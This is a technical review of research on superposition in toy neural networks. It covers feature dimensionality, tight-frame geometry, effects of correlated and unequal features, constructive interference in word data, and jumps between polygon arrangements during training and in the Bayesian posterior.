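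The argument uses the m × m matrix F = WWᵀ. For any unit vector u, uᵀFu is the sum of (W_j · u)² over all features, so it measures how crowded that direction is. An eigenvector of F is a direction that F stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue λ is the amount of stretching, which equals the crowding in that direction. Eigenvectors with the same eigenvalue form an eigenspace. If a triangle lies in a horizontal plane and a digon lies on the vertical axis, every horizontal direction has λ = 3/2 and the vertical direction has λ = 2, so the plane and the axis are the two eigenspaces.

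A feature vector may lie in one eigenspace or have parts in several. Ivanov and colleagues rewrite feature dimensionality as

D_i = ‖W_i‖² / (average of λ)

where the average weights each eigenvalue by the fraction of W_i's squared length in its eigenspace. They compare this with the feature's leverage score, a standard quantity from linear algebra:

ℓ_i = ‖W_i‖² × (average of 1/λ)

The leverage scores add up to the rank of W, which is the number of independent directions that the feature vectors span and is at most m. For positive numbers, the average of λ times the average of 1/λ is at least 1, and it equals 1 only when all the values of λ are the same. D_i is therefore at most ℓ_i, and the two are equal only when W_i lies in a single eigenspace. If the D_i add up to m, every D_i must equal ℓ_i, so each feature must lie in a single eigenspace.

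A feature that spans two eigenspaces wastes capacity, as in the example of three unit vectors in a plane at 0, 45 and 90 degrees. The most crowded direction is at 45 degrees, with λ = 2, and the perpendicular direction has λ = 1. The middle vector lies entirely in the crowded direction, so its D and its leverage score are both 1/2. Each outer vector is split equally between the two directions, so it has a leverage score of 0.75 but a D of only 0.67. The total dimensionality is 1.83, although the plane has two dimensions.

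The fractions follow from what happens inside an eigenspace. Features that share an eigenspace form a tight frame, meaning that together they crowd every direction in it equally. If k features of length 1 share an eigenspace of d dimensions, their squared lengths add up to k and spread evenly over d directions, so λ = k/d. Each feature then has

D = 1/λ = d/k

This gives each feature 1/2 of a dimension when two features share one dimension, 2/5 when five share two, and 3/8 when eight share three. Different eigenspaces of F are at right angles, so groups of features with different eigenvalues do not interfere. These groups are the factors of a tegum product.

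Parts of this argument come from earlier work. Shi and colleagues credit Scherlis and colleagues (2022) with the result that saturation produces tight frames in mutually orthogonal blocks. Fred Zhang connected D_i to leverage scores in a comment published with Elhage and colleagues' paper.

### What saturation leaves open

Ivanov and colleagues measured saturation rather than deriving it from the loss, and they say they have verified it only in toy models. They show that when all features are equally sparse, gradient descent does not rotate the eigenspaces of a tight frame, and they hypothesize that these arrangements are stable. This doesn't prove that training from random weights will reach a tight frame.

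The fit is looser at high sparsity, where the total falls slightly below m and some features spread over several eigenspaces. Ivanov and colleagues prove a limit on this spread. For example, if the total reaches 98 per cent of m, features whose D_i is at least 20 per cent below their leverage score can account for at most a tenth of the total leverage. Near-saturation therefore still constrains most of the hidden space, but a minority of features can lie away from the levels.

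Saturation also doesn't explain why there are so few levels. A tight frame needs at least as many features as dimensions, but it can have any number above that. In the example with 65 features in 30 dimensions, all 65 could form a single tight frame with D = 0.46 each, and the space would be just as full. Something else must favour the small shapes. The obvious candidate is the loss, since the quadratic network of Scherlis and colleagues tends to form one large group instead. Wide networks may also not form small shapes.

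Different shapes can have the same fraction D. Twisting the top face of a cube leaves F unchanged at every angle, so features have D = 3/8 in the cube, the antiprism and every shape between them. Ivanov and colleagues note this for the cube and the antiprism, and they use the eigenspaces of the Gram matrix to tell such shapes apart. The value 1/2 is also ambiguous, because four unit vectors at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees all have D = 1/2 although no two are opposite. Two digons at right angles have the same F, so saturation cannot explain why the features pair up.

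The simplex is the exception. Ivanov and colleagues show that a tight frame of d + 1 vectors of equal length in d dimensions must be a simplex if the vectors sum to zero. Without that condition, some of the vectors could be reversed, because reversing a vector changes neither F nor any D_i.

Reversing one vector of a digon gives two identical vectors, the "confused" solution that McGrath found for dense data. Each feature has D = 1/2 in both arrangements, but the confused solution no longer distinguishes the two features. Feature dimensionality therefore measures how much space a feature has but does not measure whether the network can still recover it. The sign of the overlap in the Gram matrix distinguishes the two arrangements.

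### Replications

Three outside groups reproduced parts of the geometry before Elhage and colleagues published it, working from an early draft and writing their own code. Sachan replicated the plot for equal features. Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing of OpenAI obtained similar plots of feature dimensionality and called the results "surprisingly easy to replicate". Spencer Becker-Kahn of the Future of Humanity Institute found consistent results in very small models. Elhage and colleagues had invited these researchers to comment, and all of them studied the same kind of network. Their results make a coding error unlikely, but they don't show that the shapes occur in other kinds of network. Elhage and colleagues thought the structure seemed "too elegant to be true" and was probably at least partly specific to the toy model.

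A partial replication from July 2026, *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, used 20 hidden dimensions, between 20 and 160 equal features, and three runs at each setting. It confirmed that superposition replaces dedicated dimensions as sparsity increases, but it did not try to identify the larger polytopes. With 160 features at S = 0.99, it found what it calls diffuse sharing, in which the network represented every feature, with an average squared length of 1.40, and each feature overlapped slightly with very many others.

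The paper reports D_i of about 0.08 for these features, but its formula leaves out the rescaling of W_i to length 1. Correcting for this gives about 0.11, so the 160 features use about 18 of the 20 dimensions, which is close to saturation. Each feature has slightly less than an equal share of 0.125. The same omission affects the results for dense data, where the paper classifies all 160 features as having their own dimension, even though that would take 160 dimensions.

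Equal features do not always form small shapes, as diffuse sharing shows, and weak competition between features may be part of the reason. Tom Henighan and Chris Olah, who co-wrote the original paper, reported in a comment published with it that cleaner shapes often emerged when more features were competing for space, especially at high sparsity. Longer training also seemed to help. The original experiment had 400 features, or 13 for each dimension, compared with 8 in the network with diffuse sharing, which had room for every feature, and only 2 in the widest networks that Ivanov and colleagues trained. Weak competition could therefore explain some of the looser fit they found at high sparsity. Unfinished training could too, since rare features take longer to learn.

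## Unequal and correlated features

The polytopes appeared in networks whose features were equally common, equally important and independent. Features of real images or text are unlikely to meet these conditions. Elhage and colleagues also trained networks on features that differed in sparsity, or that tended to occur together or apart. They had no general theory of these cases, but one of their experiments shows the clearest jump between shapes.

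### One feature rarer than the rest

Elhage and colleagues put five features, each with an importance of 1, into two hidden dimensions. They gave four of them a density of 0.05 and varied the density of the fifth. When the fifth feature's density is also 0.05, the best arrangement is a regular pentagon. As the fifth feature becomes more common, the other vectors move away from its vector, and as it becomes rarer, they move towards it. The pentagon stretches smoothly in both cases. But once the fifth feature is about 2.5 times rarer than the others, at a density of about 0.02, the best arrangement becomes two digons at right angles, and the fifth feature's vector has length zero.

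A rough calculation, with q as the density of the fifth feature, shows why. The two digons together have a loss of 0.0017, and dropping the fifth feature adds about q/3, so the total is 0.018 at q = 0.05, 0.008 at q = 0.02 and 0.005 at q = 0.01. The pentagon's loss falls more slowly as q decreases, because the four common features interfere with one another whether or not the fifth is active. With the lengths and biases that Chen and colleagues calculated, a regular pentagon has a loss of about 0.009, 0.008 and 0.007 at the same densities. The two losses are equal a little below q = 0.02, close to the measured threshold.

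The change is first-order because the two loss curves cross, and Elhage and colleagues could see it directly in their trained networks. Gradient descent has trouble moving from one geometry to another, so many runs ended in the worse of the two shapes. The researchers fitted each model several times and kept the solution with the lowest loss. Plotting the runs that ended in the worse shape also showed each shape's loss curve past the point where that shape stopped being the best. Training was much harder with two hidden dimensions than with three.

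The jump affects the five features differently. The fifth feature still has a vector just above the threshold but has none just below it. Without a vector, the hidden state contains no information about the feature, so the network can do no better than output the feature's average value, about 0.01, on every input.

The model loses one feature and still represents the other four, but the angles between them change. In a regular pentagon, the cosine between two features is 0.31 if they are adjacent and −0.81 if they are not. After the jump, the four remaining features form two opposite pairs, so each has a cosine of −1 with its partner and 0 with the other two. Each one's dimensionality rises from about 2/5 to 1/2, and it gets interference from one feature instead of four.

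### Features that occur together or apart

Correlation can cause a similar jump, even with only two features in one dimension. Let each feature have density p, and let c be the probability that both are active. The digon fails only when both are active, so its loss is c/3. The merged solution, which McGrath calls "confused", has a loss of p/3 − c/4.

| Relation between the features | c | Loss of digon | Loss of merged solution |
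|---|---|---|---|
| Never active together | 0 | 0 | p/3 |
| Independent | p² | p²/3 | p/3 − p²/4 |
| Always active together | p | p/3 | p/12 |

The two losses are equal at c = 4p/7, where each feature is active on 57 per cent of the inputs where the other is. Correlated features can reach this point however rare they are, while independent features reach it only when the data are dense, at p = 4/7. As c rises past this value, the best weights jump from (1, −1) to (0.71, 0.71), and the slope of the lowest loss changes from 1/3 to −1/4. This is again a first-order change, although its position would shift if the network had biases or could adjust the lengths.

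Elhage and colleagues tested two kinds of feature set. In a correlated set, a single random draw determines whether all the features are zero or all are active, and each active feature gets its own value. In an anticorrelated set, at most one feature is active at a time.

They first trained networks with two correlated sets of two features each, in two hidden dimensions. The two features in a set ended up at right angles, so each digon contained one feature from each set. If each set has density 0.05, these mixed digons have a total loss of 0.0017. Digons made from a single set would have a total loss of 0.033, about twenty times as much, because their two features would cancel every time they appeared.

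With two anticorrelated sets, the networks instead made each set a digon. A digon fails only on inputs that never occur in this case, so the arrangement has no loss. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) extends the idea to larger groups. When features are mutually exclusive within each group but independent across groups, the features in a group share a subspace that is orthogonal to those of the other groups.

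These shared subspaces can look as if they encode some further relationship. Ivanov and colleagues distinguish incidental interference, where unrelated features share dimensions because they rarely co-occur, from structural interference, where features share dimensions because of how they relate to one another. They illustrate structural interference with rock, paper and scissors in a triangle and heads and tails in a digon at right angles to it. But the toy model would have zero loss with this same arrangement if the only relationships were that each hand shape excludes the others and heads excludes tails, so the kind of interference can't be identified from the arrangement alone.

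Three correlated pairs in two dimensions have too little room for every pair to be at right angles without features from different pairs overlapping positively. In this case Elhage and colleagues found a hexagon with the two features of each pair side by side. Positive interference does most harm when it produces a false reading for an inactive feature, and here the other feature of the pair is never inactive. Elhage and colleagues note that six independent features would not form such a hexagon. (Chen and colleagues did find hexagons, but only one feature was ever active in their data.)

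The tendency towards right angles also appeared in a larger network, which represented two correlated sets of ten features in ten hidden dimensions. The ten vectors within each set were nearly orthogonal, so each set spanned the whole space and almost all the overlap was between sets. Elhage and colleagues call this a local almost-orthogonal basis. When only one set is active, the network has almost no superposition, even though it represents twice as many features as it has dimensions.

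Correlations also make separately trained networks more alike. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, trained small classifiers with six classes and two hidden dimensions. The similarity between arrangements from different random starts was 0.18 with uncorrelated inputs, 0.47 with pairwise correlations and 0.92 with global correlations. So when features are independent, a feature that changes partners between two such networks is weaker evidence of re-encoding, because the random start alone could have changed the partner.

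### When correlated features merge

If there is too little room even for placing correlated features side by side, the network can merge them. Elhage and colleagues trained networks on three correlated pairs in two dimensions and varied the density. The approximate ranges were:

| Density | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.05 | Hexagon, with no pairs merged |
| 0.05 to 0.15 | One pair merged |
| 0.15 to 0.2 | Two pairs merged |
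| 0.25 to 0.5 | All three pairs merged |
| Above 0.5 | The solution most like principal component analysis |

The network represents a merged pair, a and b, along a single direction that carries their principal component, (a + b)/√2, and discards the difference, (a − b)/√2. When the pair is active, the mean square of the principal component is 0.58 and that of the difference is 0.08, so merging keeps seven-eighths of the total. Merging adds p/12 to the loss for each pair, a quarter of what dropping one feature would add. On sparse data, this is still large compared with the loss from collisions between different pairs, which grows roughly as p². As density rises, collisions become the larger source of loss, and merging reduces them by freeing space.

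Merging features loses less information in this experiment than it does with independent features, which become indistinguishable when merged. The features of a pair are always present together here, so the merged direction still shows that both are present, and only their separate strengths are lost. A concept therefore survives the merger if it is the presence of a property, but not if it is the property's exact value.

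Each merger could be a jump, or the angle between the two vectors could close quickly but continuously. The number of merged pairs changes in whole steps either way. Elhage and colleagues report density ranges for this experiment but no crossing loss curves like those for the pentagon, so whether the mergers are discontinuous is an open question.

### Interference that helps

All of these experiments treat interference mainly as an error to avoid or filter out. Prieto and colleagues argue that this view is incomplete for realistic data, in which many features are correlated at once. If other active features usually indicate that a feature is present, their interference can supply part of that feature's signal. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference.

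Their first test used twelve binary features arranged in a circle, like the months of the year. For each sample, the program picks a month, adds a little noise to its position on the circle, and then switches on each feature with a probability that depends on its distance from that position. With the listed default settings, and ignoring the noise, the chosen month is active with probability 0.95, a month a quarter of the way round with probability 0.12, and the opposite month with probability 0.001. About four of the twelve features are active at once.

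Prieto and colleagues trained a network with a ReLU and one without on these data, at hidden sizes from 2 to 12. In the linear network, the leading principal components place the twelve features in order around a circle. The ReLU network also formed the circle at hidden sizes below 6, but formed digons from 6 to 10. At 12, every feature had its own dimension, and the weights no longer showed the circular pattern.

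The switch at 6 fits the geometry of digons, since twelve features need at least six dimensions to all be in digons. Opposite months also pair well because they are almost never active together. In fewer dimensions, a network that keeps all twelve features must have some positive overlap, and the circle puts that overlap between months that are often active together.

The arithmetic of the linear case shows how interference can carry the signal. If the data lie entirely within the m principal components that the network keeps, the reconstruction is exact. A feature's own contribution is ‖W_i‖² x_i, so the interference must supply the remainder:

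interference on feature i = (1 − ‖W_i‖²) x_i

With twelve features evenly spaced on a circle in two dimensions, each squared length is 1/6. A feature supplies only a sixth of its own reconstruction, and the other eleven supply the rest. Real data have some variation outside the leading components, which leaves an error. The ReLU and a negative bias can remove part of this error, so one network can both use helpful interference and filter out harmful interference.

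The circle also has much smaller weights. A network that filters out interference needs ‖W‖²_F of about n to represent n features, while the linear network's projection onto m dimensions has ‖W‖²_F of exactly m. For twelve features in six dimensions, ‖W‖²_F is 12 for the digons and 6 for the projection. Weight decay, which is commonly used in training to penalise large weights, therefore favours the projection. A small hidden size also favours the projection because it leaves less room for filtering.

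This argument shows which solution needs smaller weights, but not where the network should switch between them. The projection may also reconstruct the data less accurately, and Prieto and colleagues say they have no complete mathematical account of when each mechanism dominates.

### Months and other words in real text

Prieto and colleagues then replaced the synthetic features with words. After removing common function words, they took the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Each sample covered 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs, and each feature indicated whether a particular word appeared there. They trained the usual toy model on about 1.6 million samples. With this data, the features had realistic correlations and the researchers still knew what each one was.

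Months close together in the year appear together more often than months far apart. When Prieto and colleagues applied principal component analysis to the twelve month features in the data, the months formed a circle. The month vectors in a trained ReLU network with 1,000 hidden dimensions formed the same circle. None of the month vectors were orthogonal to one another, yet a linear decoder recovered 98% of the month features' variance (R² = 0.98). Prieto and colleagues call this linear superposition, because the features overlap but can be read without a ReLU.

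Related words, such as verbs, proper names and sports terms, also formed clusters. The clusters were distinct with 200 hidden dimensions and weaker with 800, but they reappeared at 800 when the network was trained with weight decay. This matches the weight-norm argument. The main patterns also appeared in a second text collection, OpenWebText, and in a small two-layer transformer trained to predict which words had already appeared.

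Interference between correlated words can help the network reconstruct them. When "Beatles" is the only word in the input, the network barely reconstructs it. In real passages, its R² is above 0.5, and the network reconstructs it better than in isolation in 81 per cent of the passages that contain it, because words associated with the band add to its output. When those words appear without "Beatles", the ReLU and a negative bias suppress the false signal for it. "December" similarly helps to reconstruct "Christmas", but if all twelve months are present, their effects on "Christmas" almost cancel.

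Words that the network recovered poorly, with an R² below 0.3, still fell into sensible clusters. The network can place a rare medical term near other medical terms because they occur together, even if it lacks the capacity to encode whether that particular term is present. Someone who looked only at the geometry might conclude that the network represents a word when most of the information about it is missing.

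In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) explain mathematically why the months form a circle. They study word embeddings, which are vectors learned from how often pairs of words occur together. If this frequency depends only on how far apart two months are in the year, moving every month forward by one leaves the pattern of frequencies unchanged, so the pattern's principal components must be sine and cosine waves around the year. The slowest sine and cosine together trace a circle, and faster waves add ripples to it.

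They also found that the months still form a circle when every sentence containing two months is removed, provided the embedding has a moderate number of dimensions. Many other words vary with the season, and their co-occurrences with the months are enough to preserve the order. The geometry of a group of features can therefore depend on correlations with features outside the group, which an experiment with twelve isolated months would miss. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the symmetry argument to other patterns, including the chords in Bach's chorales.

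Some circles encode values needed for a calculation and do not come from packing correlated features into a small space. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to add whole numbers modulo 113, where the count returns to zero after 112. All pairs of numbers occurred together equally often, but their vectors still formed circles because the network used the sines and cosines of angles to do the addition. Keeping only the directions that carried these values preserved 94 per cent accuracy, while removing them reduced it to 3 per cent.

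### Which shapes and switches remain

The regular pentagon and the square antiprism depend most on features being equal and independent. A difference in sparsity distorts the pentagon and eventually breaks it, and correlations can replace such shapes with hexagons of paired features, clusters or circles. Digons depend less on independence: they form with independent features, have no loss when features exclude each other, and reappear in the cyclic data once there is enough room. Shi and colleagues conclude that an observed shape has to be interpreted together with the training objective and the feature distribution, since correlation alone doesn't determine the outcome.

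Abrupt switches can also occur when features are correlated, as at the crossing at c = 4p/7. Even a linear network can switch abruptly. If a change in the data gives the next principal component more variance than the last one the network keeps, the best network abruptly replaces the old direction with the new one, which is also a first-order change.

The evidence from trained networks is weaker here than for the pentagon. Prieto and colleagues changed the hidden size in whole steps and trained a new network at each step, so they could not follow a single setting continuously through the switch from circle to digons. They also did not compare the loss curves of the two arrangements. The change may be less sudden than the threshold at 6 suggests. In their wider set of tests, which included features on a figure of eight and on a sphere, the ReLU and linear networks had similar Gram matrices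 at hidden sizes 2 and 3, but the matrices diverged as the hidden size grew.

In the text experiments, different groups of features change at different hidden sizes. As Prieto and colleagues widened the network, the months became nearly orthogonal while the first ten Roman numerals, which are rarer, still had an ordered pattern. In a network with 800 hidden dimensions, a test with an R² threshold of 0.5 classified the 522 most frequent words as being in linear superposition and another 4,073 as being in the kind that needs a nonlinear decoder. A single network can therefore contain both kinds of superposition. Even if each group switched abruptly, the network as a whole could appear to change gradually because the groups switch at different sizes.

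## Jumps during training and as data accumulate

The changes in geometry described so far come from comparing separately trained networks. Elhage and colleagues also tracked individual networks during training and found that features jump between arrangements. They treated this as a side question and showed only two examples. Chen and colleagues later used a smaller version of the toy model to work out at which arrangements training should pause. They also asked whether the same arrangements replace one another as the number of samples grows.

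### Features that change level

In one of the two examples, a large network of equal features that all end up in digons, Elhage and colleagues plotted each feature's dimensionality (the fraction of a hidden dimension it has to itself) against training time. Some features jump from one value to another, and some swap places. The loss drops suddenly at the same moments, very slightly at the first jump and more at the second.

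Because the features are equal, swapping two of them cannot change the loss, so the drops must come from a change in the overall mix of shapes. But when an individual feature's dimensionality jumps, the network has changed how it encodes that feature. Rotating the hidden space doesn't change dimensionality, so the feature's length or its overlaps with other features must have changed within a single network during one training run. The plots don't show whether the network could recover the feature throughout the jump.

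Elhage and colleagues suspect that the smooth loss curves of larger models consist of many small jumps of this kind. One plotted network is some evidence for this, but not enough to establish it.

### From merged features to an octahedron

The other example has six features, in two correlated sets of three, and three hidden dimensions, so the feature vectors can be drawn. Training passes through distinct stages that are visible in the loss curve, and in each stage the six vectors undergo a simple geometric transformation.

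Elhage and colleagues report that the network first learns the linear solution that principal component analysis would give. On sparse data the two leading components are the sums of the two sets. When a set is active, its sum carries five-sixths of the squared signal. A network that had learned only these sums would represent which set was active and roughly how strongly, but could not distinguish the three features within a set.

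Later stages separate the features, usually into an octahedron in which every digon pairs a feature from one set with a feature from the other. The three features within each set are at right angles, so they don't interfere when they appear together. If each set has density p, the octahedron has a loss of p², compared with p/4 for the best linear solution without biases. At p = 0.05, these losses are 0.0025 and 0.0125.

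Some runs reach the octahedron by going straight into an antiprism, which here means two triangles with one twisted against the other, while others sort the features into opposite pairs. Elhage and colleagues presume that the route depends on which arrangement is closest when the previous stage ends. Both routes can lead to the same shape because a regular octahedron is an antiprism.

During training, the network in this example first encodes three features as one direction and later gives each feature its own direction. The reverse happened across separately trained networks, where denser data caused features to merge.

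### A loss formula for very sparse data

Chen and colleagues chose a case simple enough to calculate, with two hidden dimensions and, in most of their work, six features. Each input has exactly one active feature, chosen with equal probability from all the features, and its value is uniform between 0 and 1. Very sparse data look like this when the empty inputs are left out.

With one active feature at a time, the expected loss has an exact formula. For six features it is

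L = (H₁ + H₂ + … + H₆) / 18

where H_i collects the errors in the output for feature i. If the feature has a vector of length l and a bias b that is zero or negative, with l² larger than −b, then

H_i = (1 − l²)² − 3(1 − l²)b + 3b² + b³/l⁴ + b³/l² + Σ (o_j + b)³/o_j

The terms before the sum are the error when feature i is active. The sum is the error from false readings of feature i when another feature is active. It includes only features whose overlap with feature i, o_j = W_i · W_j, is larger than −b, because smaller overlaps cannot overcome the bias.

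A missing feature whose output is always zero has H_i = 1. If its bias instead supplies the feature's average value of 1/12, H_i falls to 7/8.

Chen and colleagues then looked for critical points, where the slope of the loss is zero in every direction. They showed that regular polygons with four to eight corners are critical points, provided the lengths and biases have the right values and any leftover features have zero vectors. Among larger polygons, they found critical points only when the number of corners is a multiple of four. They checked all the numbers up to 203 that aren't multiples of four.

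The loss of each polygon takes a few lines of arithmetic:

- The 4-gon, two digons at right angles, reproduces four features exactly and misses two. The six values of H add up to 2, so L = 2/18 = 0.111.
- The pentagon has vectors of length 1.17046 and biases of −0.28230. For each of its features, the terms before the sum come to 0.0342 and the two neighbours add 0.0066 each, so H_i = 0.0475. With one feature missing, L = (5 × 0.0475 + 1)/18 = 0.0687, which agrees with the published value of 0.06874.
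- The hexagon has vectors of length 1.32053 and biases of −0.61814. Each feature has H_i = 0.145 and none is missing, so L = 0.04819.

Each feature in the hexagon therefore has about three times the error of a feature in the pentagon. The hexagon still has the lower total error because dropping a feature adds much more error than either kind of interference.

The hexagon's larger biases also suppress weak signals. Its output for a feature stays at zero until the feature's value exceeds 0.35, compared with 0.21 in the pentagon. The hidden vector still changes in proportion to the feature's value below these thresholds, so a different readout could detect the weak signals.

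### Where training pauses

To see whether gradient descent visits these critical points, Chen and colleagues trained networks on 1,000 samples for 4,500 passes through the data, in batches of 20. They started the networks at a 4-gon with a little random noise added, so that runs would encounter high-loss critical points early. Even so, most of the 30 random seeds produced no jump.

The runs that did jump paused at variants of the 4-gon and the pentagon, which Chen and colleagues label with plus and minus signs. A plus marks a missing feature whose bias equals the feature's average value. A minus marks a corner of the 4-gon whose bias is so negative that its output is always zero, so the network has effectively lost that feature too. The losses in this table follow from the values of H_i above.

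| Sequence of plateaus | Features reproduced | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 4++−−− → 4+−− → 4− | 1 → 2 → 3 | 0.264 → 0.215 → 0.167 |
| 4+−−− → 4−− | 1 → 2 | 0.271 → 0.222 |
| 4++−− → 4+− → 4 | 2 → 3 → 4 | 0.208 → 0.160 → 0.111 |
| 4++− → 4+ → 5 → 5+ | 3 → 4 → 5 → 5 | 0.153 → 0.104 → 0.069 → 0.062 |

Every jump in the table except the last adds exactly one feature. Among the 4-gons, each jump lowers the loss by 0.049. Going from 4+ to the pentagon lowers it by only 0.035, because the fifth feature introduces interference. In the final jump, from 5 to 5+, the network merely starts to output the average of the feature it is missing.

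Three of the sequences end with features still missing and no plus signs left. An output that is zero on every input passes no training signal back to its bias or vector, which is probably why those runs went no further.

In the jump from 4+ to the pentagon, the network continues to reproduce the same four features but encodes them differently, with an abrupt change in their overlaps. Two opposite pairs open out into part of a pentagon, the reverse of what happened when one of five features became rarer. The error on each of the four features rises from zero to about 5 per cent of the error from dropping it.

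In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues started 400 runs from a much wider range of weights, drawn from the Bayesian posterior for 100 samples, and trained each for 5,000 passes. These runs also spent most of their time on plateaus at the losses of the polygons the researchers had classified. The plateaus therefore do not depend on starting from a noisy 4-gon.

### A measure of complexity

Chen and colleagues also noticed that each time the loss stepped down, a quantity called the local learning coefficient stepped up. They describe the two curves as opposing staircases.

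The coefficient, written λ, measures how tightly a solution constrains the weights. Near a solution, the weight settings with loss within a small amount ε of the solution's own loss form a region. As ε shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks roughly as ε to the power λ. For a single weight w with loss w², the region extends √ε on either side of zero, so λ = 1/2. The loss w⁴ is flatter near zero, so the region extends to the fourth root of ε and λ = 1/4. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ.

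If the loss curves upwards quadratically in every direction that isn't flat, λ is half the number of non-flat directions. The hexagon network has 12 weights and 6 biases. Rotating the whole arrangement is the only change that doesn't affect the loss, so 17 non-flat directions remain and λ = 8.5. In the pentagon, the missing feature's bias can take any negative value, and its two weights can vary a little without overcoming that bias. These three directions are also flat, so λ = 7. In the 5+ arrangement, the missing feature's bias must be exactly 1/12 and its weight vector must be zero, so λ is 8.5 again.

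Chen and colleagues had to estimate λ for the 4-gons because such a simple count doesn't work there. Vectors at right angles have an overlap of exactly zero, which is where the ReLU switches on, so the loss curves differently on different sides of the solution. The values of λ range from 0, when all four corners are dead, to about 6.

The estimate comes from a random walk that starts at the solution and tends to stay where the loss is low. The more the loss rises on average during the walk, the larger the estimate. The walk sometimes moves to a neighbouring arrangement with a lower loss, which can make the estimate negative. Chen and colleagues excluded such walks from their table. They trust the ordering of the estimates more than the values. For the hexagon and the 5+ arrangement, which both have an exact λ of 8.5, they obtained 9.0 and 9.9. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients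 for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) notes that in this kind of estimate the walk is not theoretically guaranteed to converge.

### Why more data can change the arrangement

The coefficient matters because it appears in the posterior, the probability that Bayesian statistics assigns to each setting of the weights after N samples. The probability of a whole region of weights depends on how low the loss gets there and on how much volume has a loss close to that minimum. Only weights within about 1/N of the region's lowest loss contribute much, and their volume is proportional to N to the power −λ, apart from slower corrections. The negative logarithm of the region's total is its free energy:

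F ≈ N L + λ log N + c

Here L is the lowest loss in the region, log is the natural logarithm and c is the sum of terms that hardly change with N. The region with the lowest free energy has the most probability, and a region whose free energy is lower than another's by 1 has about 2.7 times its probability.

The loss term grows in proportion to the number of samples, N, while the complexity term grows only as log N. A simple arrangement with a high loss can therefore have most of the probability when N is small, but as N grows, a more complex arrangement with a lower loss eventually overtakes it, no matter how complex. The probability then moves from one region of weights to a separate one, so *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) calls these transitions first-order.

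For the pentagon and the hexagon, Chen and colleagues could put exact numbers into most of the formula:

| | L | λ | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 0.06874 | 7 | 3.624 |
| Hexagon | 0.04819 | 8.5 | 6.378 |

The values of c contain only the effect of the prior, the probability assigned to the weights before any data. They used a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 for every weight and bias, so c is half the sum of their squares, and the hexagon's longer vectors and larger biases count against it. Setting the two free energies equal gives

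−0.02055 N + 1.5 log N + 2.754 = 0

which has the solution N = 601. Without the difference in c, the crossing would be at about 445, so the prior has a noticeable effect even at several hundred samples.

The same formula gives the width of the transition. The odds between these two arrangements shift from nine to one in favor of the pentagon at about 480 samples to nine to one in favor of the hexagon at about 720.

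### Checking the prediction against the posterior

Chen and colleagues tested the prediction by drawing weights from the posterior with a standard sampling method. At each sample size, they generated ten datasets and ran six sampling chains on each. They classified every draw by the number of corners in the outline of its feature vectors and the number of positive biases. Hexagons became more common than pentagons among the draws at a sample size between 600 and 700.

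They inspected clusters of draws on both sides of the change to confirm that the labels matched the shapes. They also tried smaller problems. With four features, the 4-gon has zero loss and, as the theory requires, it dominated at every sample size. With five features, the pentagon replaced the 4-gon in both the prediction and the samples.

The test works only over a limited range of sample sizes. Below about 400 samples, the posterior spreads out and many draws resemble no known polygon. At 4,000 samples, the posterior sampling failed. Most chains started near the 5+ arrangement and stayed there, and only one of them reached the hexagon, although the hexagon has a lower loss and the same λ.

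The published calculation is also inconsistent. The likelihood that Chen and colleagues state contains half the squared error, but the loss in their free energy contains all of it. Restoring the factor of one half in the equation above moves the crossing from 601 to about 1,320 samples. The prediction of 601 therefore agrees with the observed range only if the sampler used the full squared error. If it used the likelihood as printed, the theory would still predict the direction of the change correctly, but the sample size would be off by about a factor of two.

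### Do jumps in training have counterparts in the posterior?

The same polygons dominate the posterior and produce the plateaus in training. Chen and colleagues argue that this happens because the posterior concentrates around the critical points of the loss, which also govern how gradient descent moves. But the transitions between polygons during training need not match those in the posterior as data accumulate.

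"Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition" proposes the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, which holds that whenever training jumps from one arrangement to another, there is some sample size at which the second arrangement overtakes the first in the posterior. The converse fails in the paper's data, because the posterior shifts from pentagon to hexagon as the sample grows, but no training run made that change. The paper suggests that the change may happen in training too, but with a low probability at each step.

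The loss formula supports that suggestion. If the sixth vector in the 5+ arrangement grows to a small length ε while the other five stay fixed, reproducing a little of the sixth feature lowers the sum of the H_i by about 1.75ε². But the other five features now cause false readings of the sixth, which raises the sum by 3.42ε². The net rise is 1.67ε², so the loss goes up at first. Growing the fifth vector in the 4+ arrangement also raises the sum, by 1.25ε². Training did get from 4+ to the pentagon, so a small rise doesn't always prevent the change. Along this route, however, a run would need the randomness of its batches to get it past the rise, and would need more of it for the sixth feature than for the fifth.

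The hypothesis is fairly easy to satisfy. Ignoring the constants, a crossing must exist whenever a jump lowers the loss and raises λ. A jump that adds a feature usually does both, because it lowers the loss and fixes the values of weights that were free before, which raises λ. A jump to an arrangement with both lower loss and lower λ would be evidence against the hypothesis, but Chen and colleagues saw none.

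They call two cases inconclusive, 4++−−− → 4+−− and 4+−−− → 4−−. The estimated λ rises from 1.9 to 2.1 in the first and from 1.6 to 1.7 in the second, with standard deviations of 0.8 to 1.0. Even if the estimates are exact, the crossings fall below 25 samples, where a formula derived for large N is unreliable.

The evidence that other crossings exist is stronger than the evidence for where they occur. Chen and colleagues put the crossing from 4+ to the pentagon near 380 samples, assuming that λ rises by 2. But the estimate of λ for the 4+ arrangement in their table is 5.8, which implies a rise of only 1.2 and a crossing at about 240 samples.

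For the jump from 5 to 5+, the formula gives a crossing near 1,600 samples, but the runs that made this jump trained on only 1,000. At that size the posterior still assigns about 30 times as much probability to the 5 arrangement as to 5+, and far more to the hexagon than to either. This is consistent with the hypothesis, which requires only that a crossing exist at some sample size. But the posterior for the actual training set would not have predicted that these runs would move to 5+.

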